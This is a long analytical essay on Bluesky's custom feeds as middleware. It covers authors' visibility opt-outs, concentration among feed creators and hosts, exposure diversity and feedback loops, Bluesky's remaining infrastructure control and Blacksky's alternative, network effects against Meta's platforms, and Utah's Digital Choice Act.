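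Hosting tools have some of the same power over feed operators that operators have over readers. Bluesky Feed Creator adds a visible advertisement for itself after every 100 posts, and operators cannot remove it. Operators who object can move to another tool, just as readers can move to another feed, but only if they know what is happening.

### Authors who want to be left out

Authors have had little say over which feeds include their posts. According to Gizmodo, users with large followings often complain that Bluesky's Discover feed exposes their posts to annoying repliers. In late August 2026, Bluesky introduced a setting that lets authors request that apps hide their posts from algorithmic recommendations.

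Bluesky has a setting that makes Discover show an author's posts only to people who already follow them. It also applies to posts published before the author turned it on, according to Bluesky's *Visibility preferences*. The setting covers the whole account, according to Engadget's *Bluesky has a new setting to help you avoid accidentally going viral*, so an author cannot promote a new book to strangers and keep a joke about their family among followers. The posts remain public, and Bluesky has no private accounts.

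For other feeds, the setting works as a request. The app publishes a small record in the author's account with the value `hideFromAlgorithmicRecommendations: true`. The protocol doesn't stop a generator from ignoring it. The author's posts still arrive in the public stream, and the generator can include the posts' identifiers in its list. Bluesky's documentation leaves the decision to each feed's operator.

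*Using the Content Visibility Declaration* (Ray, 2026) explains when Bluesky thinks operators should follow the content visibility setting. Ray suggests considering intent, meaning whether the author wants to appear in the feed, and reach, meaning how far beyond the author's network the feed could carry a post. Someone who tags a photo of moss with #forest and #photography probably would not mind appearing in a nature feed. Discover is low in intent and high in reach, because nobody can ask to be in it and it could show a post to millions of people. Feeds on a topic or from a list of accounts do not need to follow the setting.

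These tests give clear results for some feeds. Greensky takes climate posts from people who asked to join, so intent is high. Paper Skygest shows people posts from accounts they follow, so reach is low. For You recommends strangers' posts to tens of thousands of people based on their likes. This is close to Ray's description of the feeds that should consider complying.

The goblin feed is harder to classify. A woman who writes that her morning was chaos did not mean to join a feed about goblins, but the feed has a topic, so Bluesky's guidance exempts it. This hardly matters if the feed has 50 readers, but if it has 50,000, she could get the same unwanted attention that made her turn the setting on, and she would have no grounds for complaint under the guidance.

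Bluesky could enforce the request in its own app, which already hides posts from people the user has muted. It would have to decide which of about 100,000 custom feeds are topic feeds and which are general recommendations. That would give the company more control over rankings it has so far left to outsiders, and some operators would object. Leaving the decision to operators protects their freedom, but authors who want to avoid attention have to rely on operators to honour the request voluntarily.

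Feed operators have a reason to ignore the setting. If popular authors turn it on, an operator who follows it loses some of the best posts from a general feed, while a competitor who ignores it keeps them. Readers may prefer the competitor's feed without knowing why it is better. Authors may not know that their setting was ignored, because Bluesky does not tell people which custom feeds have shown their posts.

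## How varied the feeds are and what they do to the variety of posts

Bluesky has about 100,000 custom feeds, but that number is a poor guide to how varied they are. Variety can mean three different things here:

- Supplier diversity: many independent people or organisations provide feeds, and none of them has most of the audience.
- Method diversity: the feeds rank posts in different ways.
- Exposure diversity: people see posts on many subjects by many authors.

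The number of feed suppliers and the variety of what readers see can move in opposite directions. If ten birdwatchers each launch a feed of posts tagged #birds, newest first, Bluesky gains ten suppliers, but all ten feeds return the same list. If all their readers then switch to one personalised feed, only one supplier remains in use, but each reader may get a different list.

### Who makes the feeds

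The January 2026 census by Zhou and colleagues covers 88,302 feeds by 41,955 creators, at least half of whom made only one. Likes are the main public sign of a feed's popularity, and 44% of the feeds had none. The other 49,069 break down as follows:

| Likes | Feeds | Share of liked feeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 37,801 | 77.0% |
| 11–100 | 9,908 | 20.2% |
| 101–1,000 | 1,239 | 2.5% |
| Over 1,000 | 121 | 0.2% |

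The median liked feed had 3 likes and the mean was 26.9. The most-liked feed had 50,757 of the 1,319,921 total likes, or about 3.8%. The census labels this total "unique subscribers", but it equals the mean multiplied by the number of liked feeds, so someone who liked five feeds counts five times.

The feeds in the top row of the table had no more than ten likes each, and together they had at most 16% of all likes. Half of all liked feeds had three likes or fewer, for a total of at most about 74,000. The other feeds in the row had at most about 133,000 likes between them. Many feeds have hardly any following, but no single feed dominates the like count.

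Likes are a poor measure of how many people read a feed. A like remains after the person stops reading the feed. Pinning and reading are private, so someone who opens a feed every day without liking it adds nothing to the count. For You had 72,000 daily users in April, more than the number of likes any feed had collected by January. One feed operator told Zhou and colleagues that the operator's feed had to serve a million people at once during major events. If that is roughly right, the feed had about twenty or more readers for every like.

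Quelle and Bovet (2025), in *Bluesky*, give an earlier count, from a study of the network up to May 2024:

| | May 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Feeds | 39,639 | 88,302 |
| Creators | 18,352 | 41,955 |
| Likes on feeds | 295,902 | 1,319,921 |
| Mean likes per liked feed | 14.8 | 26.9 |
| Top feed's share of likes | 5.5% | 3.8% |

(Quelle and Bovet seem to have swapped two averages. They report about two likes per feed and over fourteen feeds per person, but 295,902 likes from 139,033 people is 2.1 each, so the 14.8 must belong to the feeds.)

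The number of feeds more than doubled, while the number of accounts grew about eightfold. Likes became slightly less concentrated among the top feeds. The leading feed in 2024 was the company's own, then called For You and now called Discover. It is unrelated to Spacecowboy's feed.

### Who hosts them

Thousands of independently designed feeds can run on one host's servers. Balduf, Sokoto and colleagues (2024) reported in *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* that SkyFeed hosted 85.86% of the feeds they could find in spring 2024, and that the top three services together hosted 95.8%.

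Economists often measure this kind of concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of every supplier's squared share. It equals 1 if one supplier has the whole market and 0.1 if ten suppliers have equal shares. SkyFeed contributes 0.8586² = 0.737. The next two hosts, Bluefeed and Goodfeeds, together add about 0.005, and the rest can add no more than 0.002. The total is about 0.74, equivalent to a market with 1.35 equal-sized hosts.

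The index is far lower for the people who made the feeds. For *n* suppliers, it equals (1 + σ²/μ²)/*n*, where μ is the mean number of feeds per supplier and σ is the standard deviation. Quelle and Bovet's figures for creators (*n* = 18,352, μ = 2.161, σ = 13.931) give 0.002. The supply of feeds was therefore extremely spread out among creators but extremely concentrated among hosts at almost the same date.

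The result also depends on what each host gets credit for:

| Share of | SkyFeed | Goodfeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Feeds | 85.86% | 4.36% |
| Likes | 61.2% | 1.2% |
| Posts returned | 30.3% | 35.6% |

Goodfeeds returned more posts than SkyFeed with about a twentieth as many feeds, but it received few likes. Of the three measures (feeds, posts and likes), likes are probably the closest to audience, though imperfect. Measured by likes, SkyFeed contributes 0.37 to the index.

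SkyFeed's current share is unknown because there seems to be no newer census of hosts. If it had kept the roughly 34,700 feeds it had in 2024 and gained none, it would have had 39% of the feeds in the January 2026 census and contributed 0.15 to the index. Its true share is probably higher, because it kept attracting new feeds, although some operators have left. Of the 24 operators whom Zhou and colleagues interviewed, ten used Graze, seven used SkyFeed, four used Bluesky Feed Creator and three had built their own systems. Graze started only in November 2024, so these numbers suggest a shift towards it, but the 24 volunteers are not a representative sample.

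Hosts can also disappear. When blueskyfeeds.com announced that it would close in July 2025, Graze offered the operators of feeds hosted there an automatic transfer (*Breaking news*). This saved feeds that might otherwise have stopped working, but it left fewer hosts.

### Many subjects, few methods

A hosting service's features limit how feed operators can rank posts. In 2024 SkyFeed was the only hosting service that supported regular expressions, and operators who wanted a personalised feed there had to set it up by hand. Most people with personalised feeds ran their own servers.

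Most custom feeds still apply much the same method to different keywords. Of the 24 operators interviewed, 23 used keywords, sometimes together with a list of approved accounts. The census recorded a non-chronological order for only 15.1% of feeds.

The same method can still produce very different lists of posts. Balduf and colleagues found a Japanese feed that tracked hundreds of thousands of posts about ramen, and a feed that collected everything in Hebrew. A reader who wants posts about ramen gains more from another keyword feed than from a new ranking formula. The study detected 46 languages in the feeds' descriptions, of which 45% were in English and 36% in Japanese.

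Personalised feeds made up only 0.09% of the total in 2024, or about 36 feeds, but they were among the most liked. Some looked empty to the researchers because they returned nothing to the blank accounts used for the survey. The January 2026 census may have the same problem. It found no posts in 21,517 feeds, or 24.4%. Most of those are probably abandoned or badly configured, but a few could be popular feeds that returned nothing to an unfamiliar account.

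In 2026 Spacecowboy's For You became the most-liked custom feed. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that the most popular feeds in an open system still reproduce the centralised, personalised algorithms that came before. Their interpretation has some support, because For You learns from people's behaviour and improves through experiments, as the large platforms' feeds do, and it has attracted far more readers than nearly all the keyword-based feeds.

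The most liked feed in 2024 was already a personalised one, run by Bluesky. The leading feed is now For You, which is run by an outsider, so the top of the list has more variety in who runs the feeds but not in the type of method. The technique has converged with that of the large platforms, but For You's aims differ from those of a typical commercial feed. It has no advertisements to sell, does not use clicks or viewing time, and penalises popular posts. Its operator judges new versions by how often people press "show more" and "show less".

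People still use other methods despite the popularity of one feed. Six of the ten most-liked feeds in 2024 served a subject or a community, including science, art and two for furries (fans of animal characters with human traits). If many people prefer personalised ranking when they can choose freely, the lack of variety in what they use partly reflects their tastes.

### Which posts and authors people see

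To measure exposure diversity properly, researchers would need to know which posts appeared on people's screens. Outsiders do not have this information, but they can record which posts public feeds return.

Wang and Singhal (2026), in *Predicting Custom-Feed Returns for New Bluesky Posts*, followed 5,000 custom feeds from 30 June to 6 July 2026 and checked the top 50 posts in each about once an hour. Only 3,079 of the feeds returned any of the week's new posts within a day of publication. About 9% of the 6.66 million posts in the two-day test sample appeared in at least one feed within a day of publication.

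The true proportion is higher, because the study covered only about one feed in twenty and could not include personalised lists. Still, many posts probably reach nobody through a custom feed. Replies are especially unlikely to appear in one, since the median feed in the January census contained none. Posts with pictures do much better, since 75% of posts in the median feed included media.

An author's past appearances in feeds help predict which feeds will show a new post. For posts that reached at least one feed, Wang and Singhal ranked the feeds by how often they had previously shown the author. The top ten included a feed that showed the post 44% of the time. Matching the post's wording to the feeds did slightly worse, at 41%. An author's past appearances could be predictive simply because people tend to keep posting about the same topics.

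To separate the effect of a post's author from that of its subject, Wang and Singhal (2026), in *Whose Posts Get Ranked*, compared identical posts that different people had published within two hours of each other. They took repeated snapshots of 1,366 feeds between February and April 2026 and found 64,853 matched sets in 250 feeds. In 33% of the sets, a feed listed one copy and left out another. In 6.8%, one copy was in the top ten while another was missing.

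The researchers scored each copy by dividing 1 by its place, so first place is worth 1, tenth place 0.1 and absence 0. Authors whom the feed had not shown before scored 0.061 lower for the same text. That is like dropping from sixth place to ninth or tenth, or from sixteenth place to not appearing. When a new author was compared with one the feed had already shown, the new author's copy ranked higher only 16% of the time. Having more followers didn't help much, as new authors with more followers than their rivals still ranked lower in 74% of the comparisons.

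Wang and Singhal compare this pattern to the feedback loops that favour popular items in centralised recommendation systems. For many of the feeds, it seems at least as likely that operators chose which accounts to include. Most of the duplicates were news and sports headlines, fan hashtags or greetings, and a news feed limited to approved outlets would always include the newspaper's own post and leave out a copy by an unknown account. Some of the copies may be spam that an operator has blocked. The researchers could not see the feeds' rules, so they could not tell whether the pattern came from a feedback loop or a deliberate list of accounts. In either case, newcomers are at a disadvantage on many feeds, and adding more feeds doesn't guarantee that two people who post the same thing will get the same exposure.

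### How popularity feeds on itself

Collaborative filtering, the method behind For You, can create a loop of this kind without any list of approved authors. Each like on a post gives the algorithm more ways to find it, so more people see the post and some of them like it too.

Position makes the effect stronger, because more people see a post at the top of a feed than one further down. Suppose two posts that readers would like equally in the same position start with 10 likes and 5 likes, and a feed puts the first at the top and the second in fifth place. If the top place brings 40 new likes a day and fifth place brings 10, the posts will have 50 and 15 likes after one day, and 90 and 25 after two. The first post started with twice as many likes as the second and now has 3.6 times as many.

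Most feeds favour recent posts, so any feedback loop that promotes a single post soon ends. But the post's author may keep the followers gained from it and begin the next post with an advantage. Attention on Bluesky is already very uneven. In Quelle and Bovet's data, accounts with at least one follower had 43 on average, while the most-followed had 755,584. *The Rise of Bluesky* (2025) also found a few highly influential accounts, as earlier research had on Twitter and Weibo.

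Running a feed may add to this inequality. Balduf and colleagues found that accounts whose feeds had more likes also tended to have more followers (correlation 0.53), while the number of feeds an account had made was unrelated to how many followers it had. They conclude that a good feed attracts followers, but well-known people may also get likes for their feeds more easily.

A recommender can widen the range of authors each person reads while narrowing the range read by the group as a whole. Suppose ten people each read two different authors, with no overlap, for a total of 20. If a recommender leads them all to read the same four authors instead, each person reads twice as many as before, but the group's total falls to four.

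*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) found this pattern with simulated shoppers. As recommendations gained more influence over purchases, most of the systems tested increased the variety that individuals explored but reduced the variety across the whole group. The largest fall was 28%, with a collaborative filtering model called LightGCN. Another such model, NeuMF, increased individual exploration the most, and the group's variety fell at first but then returned to about its original level. Posts lose their interest within days, so the percentages for shopping may not apply to For You. But the NeuMF result shows that collaborative filtering does not have to reduce the group's variety.

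For You's popularity penalty counteracts the loop by making a like on an obscure post count for more than a like on a popular one. The penalty applies to posts rather than people, so a celebrity's less popular posts can benefit too.

Feeds for small accounts deal with the problem more directly. One operator interviewed by Zhou and colleagues accepts posts only from accounts below a certain number of followers, and regular readers help these newcomers reach more people. Authors who gain enough followers pass the limit and make room for others. Another operator lets any reader add a post to the feed by replying to it with a keyword, so the selection does not depend on one person or on earlier likes. A large platform could offer similar feeds, but on Bluesky the operators could create them without first persuading the platform.

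### Whether chosen feeds sort people by opinion

One objection to letting people choose their feeds is that they will choose feeds that match their views and stop seeing others. This is hard to test on Bluesky because most of its users were politically similar before they chose a feed. Quelle and Bovet rated the news sources that users linked to, and on that basis classified 75.3% of those users as left of centre and 4.8% as right of centre.

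Even so, people divided into camps on individual issues. Quelle and Bovet examined about 30,000 users who posted repeatedly about the Israel–Palestine conflict. They found a large cluster ranging from neutral to pro-Palestinian and a smaller pro-Israeli one. Users tended to connect with people who shared their view. On politics in general, people also replied to a narrower range of users than they followed.

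Custom feeds are unlikely to have caused much of this clustering. By May 2024, only 139,033 of about 5 million users, or 2.8%, had liked any feed. Likes understate how many people read feeds, but following and replying seem to have been enough to produce the clusters. *Online Homogeneity Can Emerge Without Filtering Algorithms or Homophily Preferences* (2025) argues that like-minded groups can form through ordinary interaction, even if no algorithm filters posts and nobody prefers similar people.

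This evidence does not fully answer the objection. The same paper cites studies in which people's own behaviour sorted them more strongly than algorithms did. If so, giving people more control over their feeds could make the sorting worse.

How varied the posts are probably depends a great deal on the type of feed. A keyword feed about cranes brings birdwatchers together whatever their politics, and may show Ben posts from people he would never have followed. For You finds posts through people with similar likes, so if Ben likes left-wing posts, it will tend to show him what other left-wing people like. A political feed limited to approved accounts can leave out the other side completely.

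No one seems to have published a comparison of the political range of posts in these types of feed. An operator who records which posts each reader received could make one by comparing those posts with posts from the accounts the reader follows. An outsider would need the operator's help to do this for a personalised feed.

Some feeds bring similar people together on purpose. Blacksky, which promotes posts by Black users, was among the ten most-liked feeds in 2024. Whether such a feed widens or narrows the range of people its readers see depends on what they would otherwise read. Someone whose Following feed is full of white journalists will see a wider range after adding Blacksky, but the range may narrow for someone who reads only Blacksky.

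## Whether a choice of algorithms weakens dominant platforms

Francis Fukuyama and colleagues in the Stanford working group proposed middleware because they were worried about elections, not because people disliked their feeds. Fukuyama's *Making the Internet Safe for Democracy* (2021) describes the danger as large platforms' power to amplify or silence voices on a scale that could change major political outcomes.

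Fukuyama, Barak Richman and Ashish Goel compared the power of dominant platforms to a loaded gun on a table, according to Democracy Digest's *How to save democracy from technology*. In their view, the current owners probably won't misuse it, but someone with worse intentions could replace them, so an owner's good behaviour does not make a platform safe.

Fukuyama found four other remedies inadequate: breaking up the companies, regulating content, letting users move their data, and tightening privacy law. Breaking up Facebook would take years, and one of the pieces could grow as large as the original, because people join the network that their friends use. Middleware would leave the company whole and take away only its exclusive control over ranking. It would also spare the government from deciding what people may say.

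Several critics replied that middleware would not stop toxic content and might spread more of it. Donovan (2021) supported giving users more control but thought Fukuyama had defined the problem too narrowly. Fukuyama, in *The Future of Platform Power*, answered that neither governments nor companies could legitimately use their power to suppress toxic content, and called middleware the most politically realistic way forward. The critics wanted to limit toxic content and Fukuyama wanted to limit the power of any single company, so if many people chose a vicious feed, middleware would fail by the critics' standard but not by his.

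### Keller's four problems

Daphne Keller, a specialist in internet law at Stanford, liked the idea, partly because it did not violate the First Amendment. But her essay in the same exchange, *The Future of Platform Power* (2021), listed four problems that somebody would have to solve first:

- Can outside companies process a platform's enormous quantity of data?
- How does everyone get paid?
- Who bears the cost of curating content?
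- What happens to users' privacy?

Fukuyama and Keller contributed to the 2024 middleware report by Hogg and colleagues, which treats these problems as unresolved. Its summary still lists building secure systems that can handle large platforms among the technical challenges, and loss of privacy among the risks. On payment and access, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Enabling a Thriving Middleware Market*, an article drawn from the report, calls for better incentives, fewer regulatory barriers and cooperation from platforms. The largest platforms have little reason to cooperate.

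Bluesky has since provided a practical test. Zhou and colleagues argue that its custom feeds are the first widely used middleware for recommending posts.

Bluesky's experience has largely answered the objection about feasibility. For You serves its 72,000 daily users from a gaming PC with 96 gigabytes of memory and 4 terabytes of storage (Willison, 2026). Threads, Meta's network for short posts, reached 500 million monthly users in June 2026, according to a TechCrunch headline linked in *Наступний крок еволюції соціальних мереж* (Сизов, 2026). That is about 48 times Similarweb's estimate for Bluesky's app in the same month. If activity grew in proportion, For You would need 4.6 terabytes of memory, and its database would grow from 419 gigabytes to about 20 terabytes. A company could run a system of that size, though it would be beyond a hobbyist working at home.

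The evidence so far supports the objection about revenue. Most operators are volunteers, and even a large news feed earns only a few thousand dollars a year from advertising.

Curation has cost less than Keller feared, mainly because Bluesky still does the most unpleasant part, moderating what its app displays. The operator of a bird feed can therefore concentrate on whether posts are about birds. A group that wants to replace Bluesky's moderation has to find its own moderators. Blacksky, which grew out of a feed for Black users, had six moderators in 2024.

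Letting outside companies rank a feed makes privacy difficult because the feed contains other people's posts. Suppose Ben's cousin shares a photo with 30 relatives on Facebook, and Ben asks an outside company to rank his feed. The company needs access to the photo, but the cousin never agreed to that. Bluesky avoids the problem because its posts are public. *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026) notes that Bluesky's protocol provides no confidentiality for individual records.

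We can therefore learn little from Bluesky's experience about ranking private posts. Bluesky's *AT Protocol Roadmap (Spring 2026)* (2026) describes plans to support such posts as "permissioned data", which only approved people and services can read. Once people use it, feed operators will face the same question about Ben's cousin.

### Who controls the rest of Bluesky

People outside the company run nearly all of Bluesky's custom feeds, but a post passes through several other services before it reaches a user, and Bluesky runs the main version of each.

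| Job | Main provider | Independent alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Storing accounts and posts | Bluesky | Blacksky, Eurosky, Northsky and many small servers |
| Collecting posts (Relay) | Bluesky | Blacksky |
| Indexing posts and assembling feeds (App View) | Bluesky | Blacksky |
| Recording where each account is stored | Bluesky | Copies that others can read but not change |
| App and default feeds | Bluesky | Blacksky, mu.social and others |

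Articles about Bluesky often cite a 2024 figure that 98.9% of accounts are on the company's own servers. In April 2026, gui.do's *AT Protocol PLC directory counter* found about 61 million accounts on Bluesky's servers and 23 million (27%) elsewhere, but about 22 million of the accounts elsewhere were bots on a single host, pds.trump.com.

Without those bots, roughly 1 million accounts, or 1.6%, were outside. The published numbers are rounded, so the true share could be anything up to about 3%. The count also includes every identity ever registered, even spam and deleted accounts, so it is a poor guide to where active people are.

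About 3% of the accounts created in the second week of November 2026 used an independent host. If that proportion stayed the same, the share of all accounts outside Bluesky would approach 3%, and would exceed it only if existing users moved to independent hosts.

Are We Decentralized Yet?, a website that tracks this kind of concentration, uses the Herfindahl index, which runs from 0 to 1, and treats all the company's servers as one supplier. On the site, scores above 0.25 count as highly concentrated. A supplier with 98.4% of accounts gives an index of about 0.97, and the index would still be 0.94 if the outside share were 3%.

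The choice of which servers a relay collects from may matter more than storage. *From Conversations to Commitments* describes this choice as the protocol's control point. If Bluesky's relay stopped collecting from a server, every feed that relied on the relay would stop receiving new posts from that server's users. The feed operators would not have changed anything, and some might not notice.

The App View and the app can also hide a post, even if a custom feed returns it. Fukuyama worried about the power to amplify voices and to silence them, and custom feeds mainly divide the power to amplify. A bird feed can promote Ben's posts about cranes even if Bluesky's own feed ignores them, but no feed can make his posts visible in Bluesky's app if the company bans him.

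### Blacksky's independent version

An outsider can end the company's control over the second power by running the other services too. *Bluesky Report* noted in mid-2025 that people could now use the network without any of the company's infrastructure if they had a separate data server, relay, App View and app.

Blacksky has built all four. According to New_ Public, its relay holds a copy of every known account's data and gets much of its funding from community donations. Its App View was running by January 2026, and its app entered public beta on 29 July. The app has its own default feeds and moderation, so it changes what people see even if they never choose a feed.

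Bluesky once banned a user whom many people in the Blacksky community wanted to keep. After Blacksky's app moved to its own database, it could show that user's posts again. This limits Bluesky's power, but only over people who use Blacksky's app.

Blacksky reports more than two million users, meaning people who have used its feeds and moderation service, not necessarily people who keep their accounts there. Most of them could use Blacksky's feed and still depend on Bluesky for everything else.

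Such alternatives are likely to remain few because each full App View needs an index of the whole network. Christine Lemmer-Webber, who worked on ActivityPub, made a related criticism in *How decentralized is Bluesky really?* in November 2024. A small community can run a small Mastodon server because the server can keep only the posts relevant to its own users, whereas a complete alternative on Bluesky has to process everyone's posts even if it has 500 users. Indexing the whole network makes it easy to find posts from across it, but also makes the company expensive to replace.

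Bluesky has helped projects that could replace it. One of its engineers gave Blacksky technical support, and the company is paying for a public mirror of the network's data, which fig is building (*Introducing Hubble*, 2026). A company trying to lock users in would be unlikely to do either. But the power Bluesky still holds over the network is a reason to plan for different owners, who could end the grants and technical help, though they could not easily take back software that others already run.

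### What leaving requires

Leaving can be simple for a user. Europe Atmosphere's *Your social media, at home in Europe* tells people to switch to an app called mu.social and move their accounts to Eurosky, which changes only the end of the username. Eurosky is part of a Dutch non-profit organisation and lets people move again later.

These steps change the app and the storage, the two parts the user deals with directly. The new app may still use Bluesky's relay and App View, but most users would have no reason to check whether it does.

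Moving would be harder if the company wanted to prevent it. Rob, who blogs about the protocol, explains that whoever holds an account's "rotation key" can approve its move to another server. The current server manages at least one of these keys for every account, and users can add their own. If Ben had not added one and his server suddenly closed or its operator refused to cooperate, he could lose the ability to move his identity. A public mirror might still have his posts, but it could not be used to approve the move.

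Even with his own key, Ben would need the directory that records where accounts are stored. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Decentralized Social Media Platforms* notes that identifiers still run through Bluesky. Other people can keep copies of the directory, but changes go through the company's version.

Bluesky's *Protocol Check-in (Fall 2025)* (2025) said that governance of the protocol should outlive the company, and set out plans to transfer the directory to an independent organisation. By March 2026 the company had reported progress, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, had approved a working group for the protocol. Until the transfer is complete, users who leave Bluesky's servers still depend on the company for the directory.

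### Why a small network need not shrink a large one

Bluesky could solve all of these problems and still have little effect on Meta. Even if every monthly user of Bluesky's app had quit Threads, the loss would equal only about 2% of Threads' present audience, and many people use both.

The main obstacle is that people want to be where their contacts are, which can matter more to them than a better feed. Suppose Ben has 40 contacts on a large network and five others on a small one. Each contact is worth one point to him, half for reading that person's posts and half for having that person read his. The small network's better ranking is worth another 10 points, which brings its total to 15, compared with 40 for the large network.

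| Arrangement | Value of large network | Value of small network |
|---|---|---|
| No connection between them | 40 | 15 |
| Posts flow from large to small only | 42.5 | 35 |
| Posts flow both ways | 45 | 55 |
| No connection, but the large network allows outside ranking | 50 | 15 |

If the two networks are not connected, Ben stays on the large one even though he prefers the small one's feed. He would switch if 13 of his 40 contacts moved first, but each of them may also be waiting for others. The better ranking decides his choice only when posts flow both ways between the networks. If he can use both, he may join the small network without leaving the large one. The small network then grows, and the large one loses only some of his time.

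As the last row shows, middleware might not shrink the platforms. If Ben could get better ranking without leaving, he would have even less reason to leave. Middleware on Facebook could therefore divide control over what people see while strengthening Facebook's hold on their accounts and its advertising business. Fukuyama would probably accept this, since he was mainly concerned with political power, but someone who wants more competition between social networks might not.

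Economists have studied the choice between connected and separate networks since the 1980s. In *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985), Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro assumed that each customer buys from one firm and values its product more if they expect many others to use a compatible one. The firms choose how much to sell, and customers' expectations turn out to be right. In this model, one firm can dominate simply because everyone expects it to. Firms with large networks tend to oppose compatibility even when it would benefit society, while firms with small networks tend to favour it.

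The model's result fits the behaviour of social media companies quite well, but its assumptions don't match how social media works. Social media is usually free to users and funded by advertising, and people can join several networks. Using several networks weakens the pull of the largest, so people may be less locked in than the model suggests.

Even if a platform opened its ranking to other companies, few might be able to compete. Suppose one million people each see one advertisement a day at $1 per 1,000 views, and ranking services receive 70% of the revenue. They would share $21,000 a month. Assuming equal audiences and no wages, that could support at most ten services costing $2,000 a month each, or 85 costing $245 a month, which is what For You would cost to run on a rented server.

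A larger network would not necessarily support more recommendation services. A network with 48 times as many people would earn 48 times as much from advertising, but a service that analyses every post would also have about 48 times as many posts to process. The number of services would stay near ten unless the cost per post fell or services shared an index, an option MySky offers. Unequal audiences would reduce the number, while volunteers and grants would raise it.

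### Feed controls on the large platforms

A small network might also weaken a large one's control by offering a feature that users then demand from other platforms. In 2025 and 2026 the large platforms introduced more user controls, but they continued to do the ranking themselves.

In February 2026, Threads introduced "Dear Algo", which let users ask for more or less of something, such as posts about podcasts, by publishing a post. Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution* (2026) reports that on 16 June Threads added "Your Algo", which lets users make such requests privately. According to Сизов, a request lasts one, three or seven days. A user who wants a permanent change would therefore have to keep repeating the request.

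Instagram's "Your Algorithm" shows users the topics behind their recommendations and lets them change the list. It started with short videos in December 2025 and reached the main feed in June 2026. Bell (2026), in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*, noted that users still could not request more posts from accounts they follow. Later that month, Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram tests more algorithm controls*, wrote that further experiments also left out some of users' biggest requests.

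On 13 October Meta announced Facebook controls that accept requests in the user's own words. Trattner (2026) reports in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* that recommendations can change within the same session, but that Meta combines the request with its existing signals. TikTok lets people adjust topics and filter keywords.

Trattner, who researches news recommendation, asks what happens when a user's instruction conflicts with what they do next. In his example, someone reads about an illness for two weeks because a friend is waiting for test results. The results are reassuring, but the feed may keep showing posts about the illness. If the user asks for fewer of them and then pauses on one, the platform has to decide whether to give more weight to the request or the pause.

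On Facebook, Meta decides what the ranking algorithm optimises for. Users can say which topics they want to see, but Meta can remove those controls at any time, and no competitor can offer a better version inside its apps. On Bluesky, people outside the company can also decide what a feed's algorithm optimises for. A user can pick a feed that ignores their behaviour altogether, or use MySky and set the weight on engagement themselves.

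The large platforms' controls may still help more people. If 2% of Threads' monthly users tried "Your Algo", that would be 10 million people, about as many as use Bluesky's app in a month. A topic request is enough for people who only want more baseball in their feed.

It is unclear how much Bluesky influenced Meta's tools for adjusting feeds through written requests. Meta would have had reason to build them without Bluesky, because language models made such requests easier to interpret and, as Ammon News points out, feeds closer to users' interests can increase engagement. The tools give users an engagement-driven feed that uses more information about their interests, but they leave Meta's power to amplify or silence voices almost unchanged.

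### Laws that would force platforms to open

Large platforms have little reason to give outside developers access, and those that do can later withdraw it. Twitter welcomed outside developers in its early years and later restricted them. In September 2026 Masnick and Beadon (2026) reported that X had shut off Nitter and Xcancel, which they called the last ways to read posts on X without being tracked by it. Masnick has an interest in the matter because he sits on Bluesky's board, but the closures illustrate why many supporters of middleware want legislation. Zuckerman and Brickman (2025), for example, argue for middleware supervised by the US Federal Trade Commission.

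Utah has gone furthest towards requiring openness. Its governor signed the Digital Choice Act on 27 March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Utah Digital Choice Act (HB 418)* (2025). The Utah Legislature's *Utah Digital Choice Act* (2025) sets an effective date of 1 July 2026. Social media companies must use an open protocol to let users in Utah share their data with other services, and let third parties read a user's posts with that user's consent. The state can fine companies up to $2,500 per violation, but must enforce the law within its existing budget.

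The act does not require platforms to allow outside ranking. It exempts "proprietary algorithms, ranking systems, or other internal operating mechanisms" and does not make a platform display a list that someone else has ranked. An outside company could collect Ben's own posts with his permission, but to rank his Facebook feed it would need posts by everyone he follows and a way to show him the result.

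The law is better suited to helping people leave, and even this part will weaken. On 3 March 2026 a legislator proposed a version of a new bill that would have repealed the law (Utah Legislature, draft). The legislature instead passed the *Data Sharing Amendments* (2026), which take effect on 1 July 2027.

Some of the changes strengthen users' rights. Companies will have to share data continuously in real time, and provide a copy of a user's data within five business days. They will also need consent from Ben's contacts before sharing their data as part of his list of connections. This requirement deals with Keller's worry about privacy, but makes the transferred list less complete, because some contacts will never answer the request.

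Other changes favour the platforms. The amended law no longer requires a company to offer competitors an equivalent of its own internal interfaces, and it says that no company has to receive data. A large network could therefore send posts to other networks but refuse to receive any, as in the second row of the table above. Even if all 40 of Ben's contacts consented, he could read their posts from the small network but they could not read his, so he would still be better off staying on the large one.

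The EU's Digital Markets Act, as adopted in 2022, requires the largest messaging services to connect with competitors on request but does not extend this duty to social media feeds.

Courts may also encourage openness by treating platforms differently according to how much control they give users. A German court named Mastodon and Bluesky as examples of networks that could keep the legal protection for companies that host other people's posts, according to *The Algorithm, Apparently Chronological* (Connected Places, September 2026). Connected Places thinks the court misunderstood Bluesky's feeds. But if other courts adopt the court's reasoning, a large platform could have a financial reason to give users more control over ranking, even where no law requires it.
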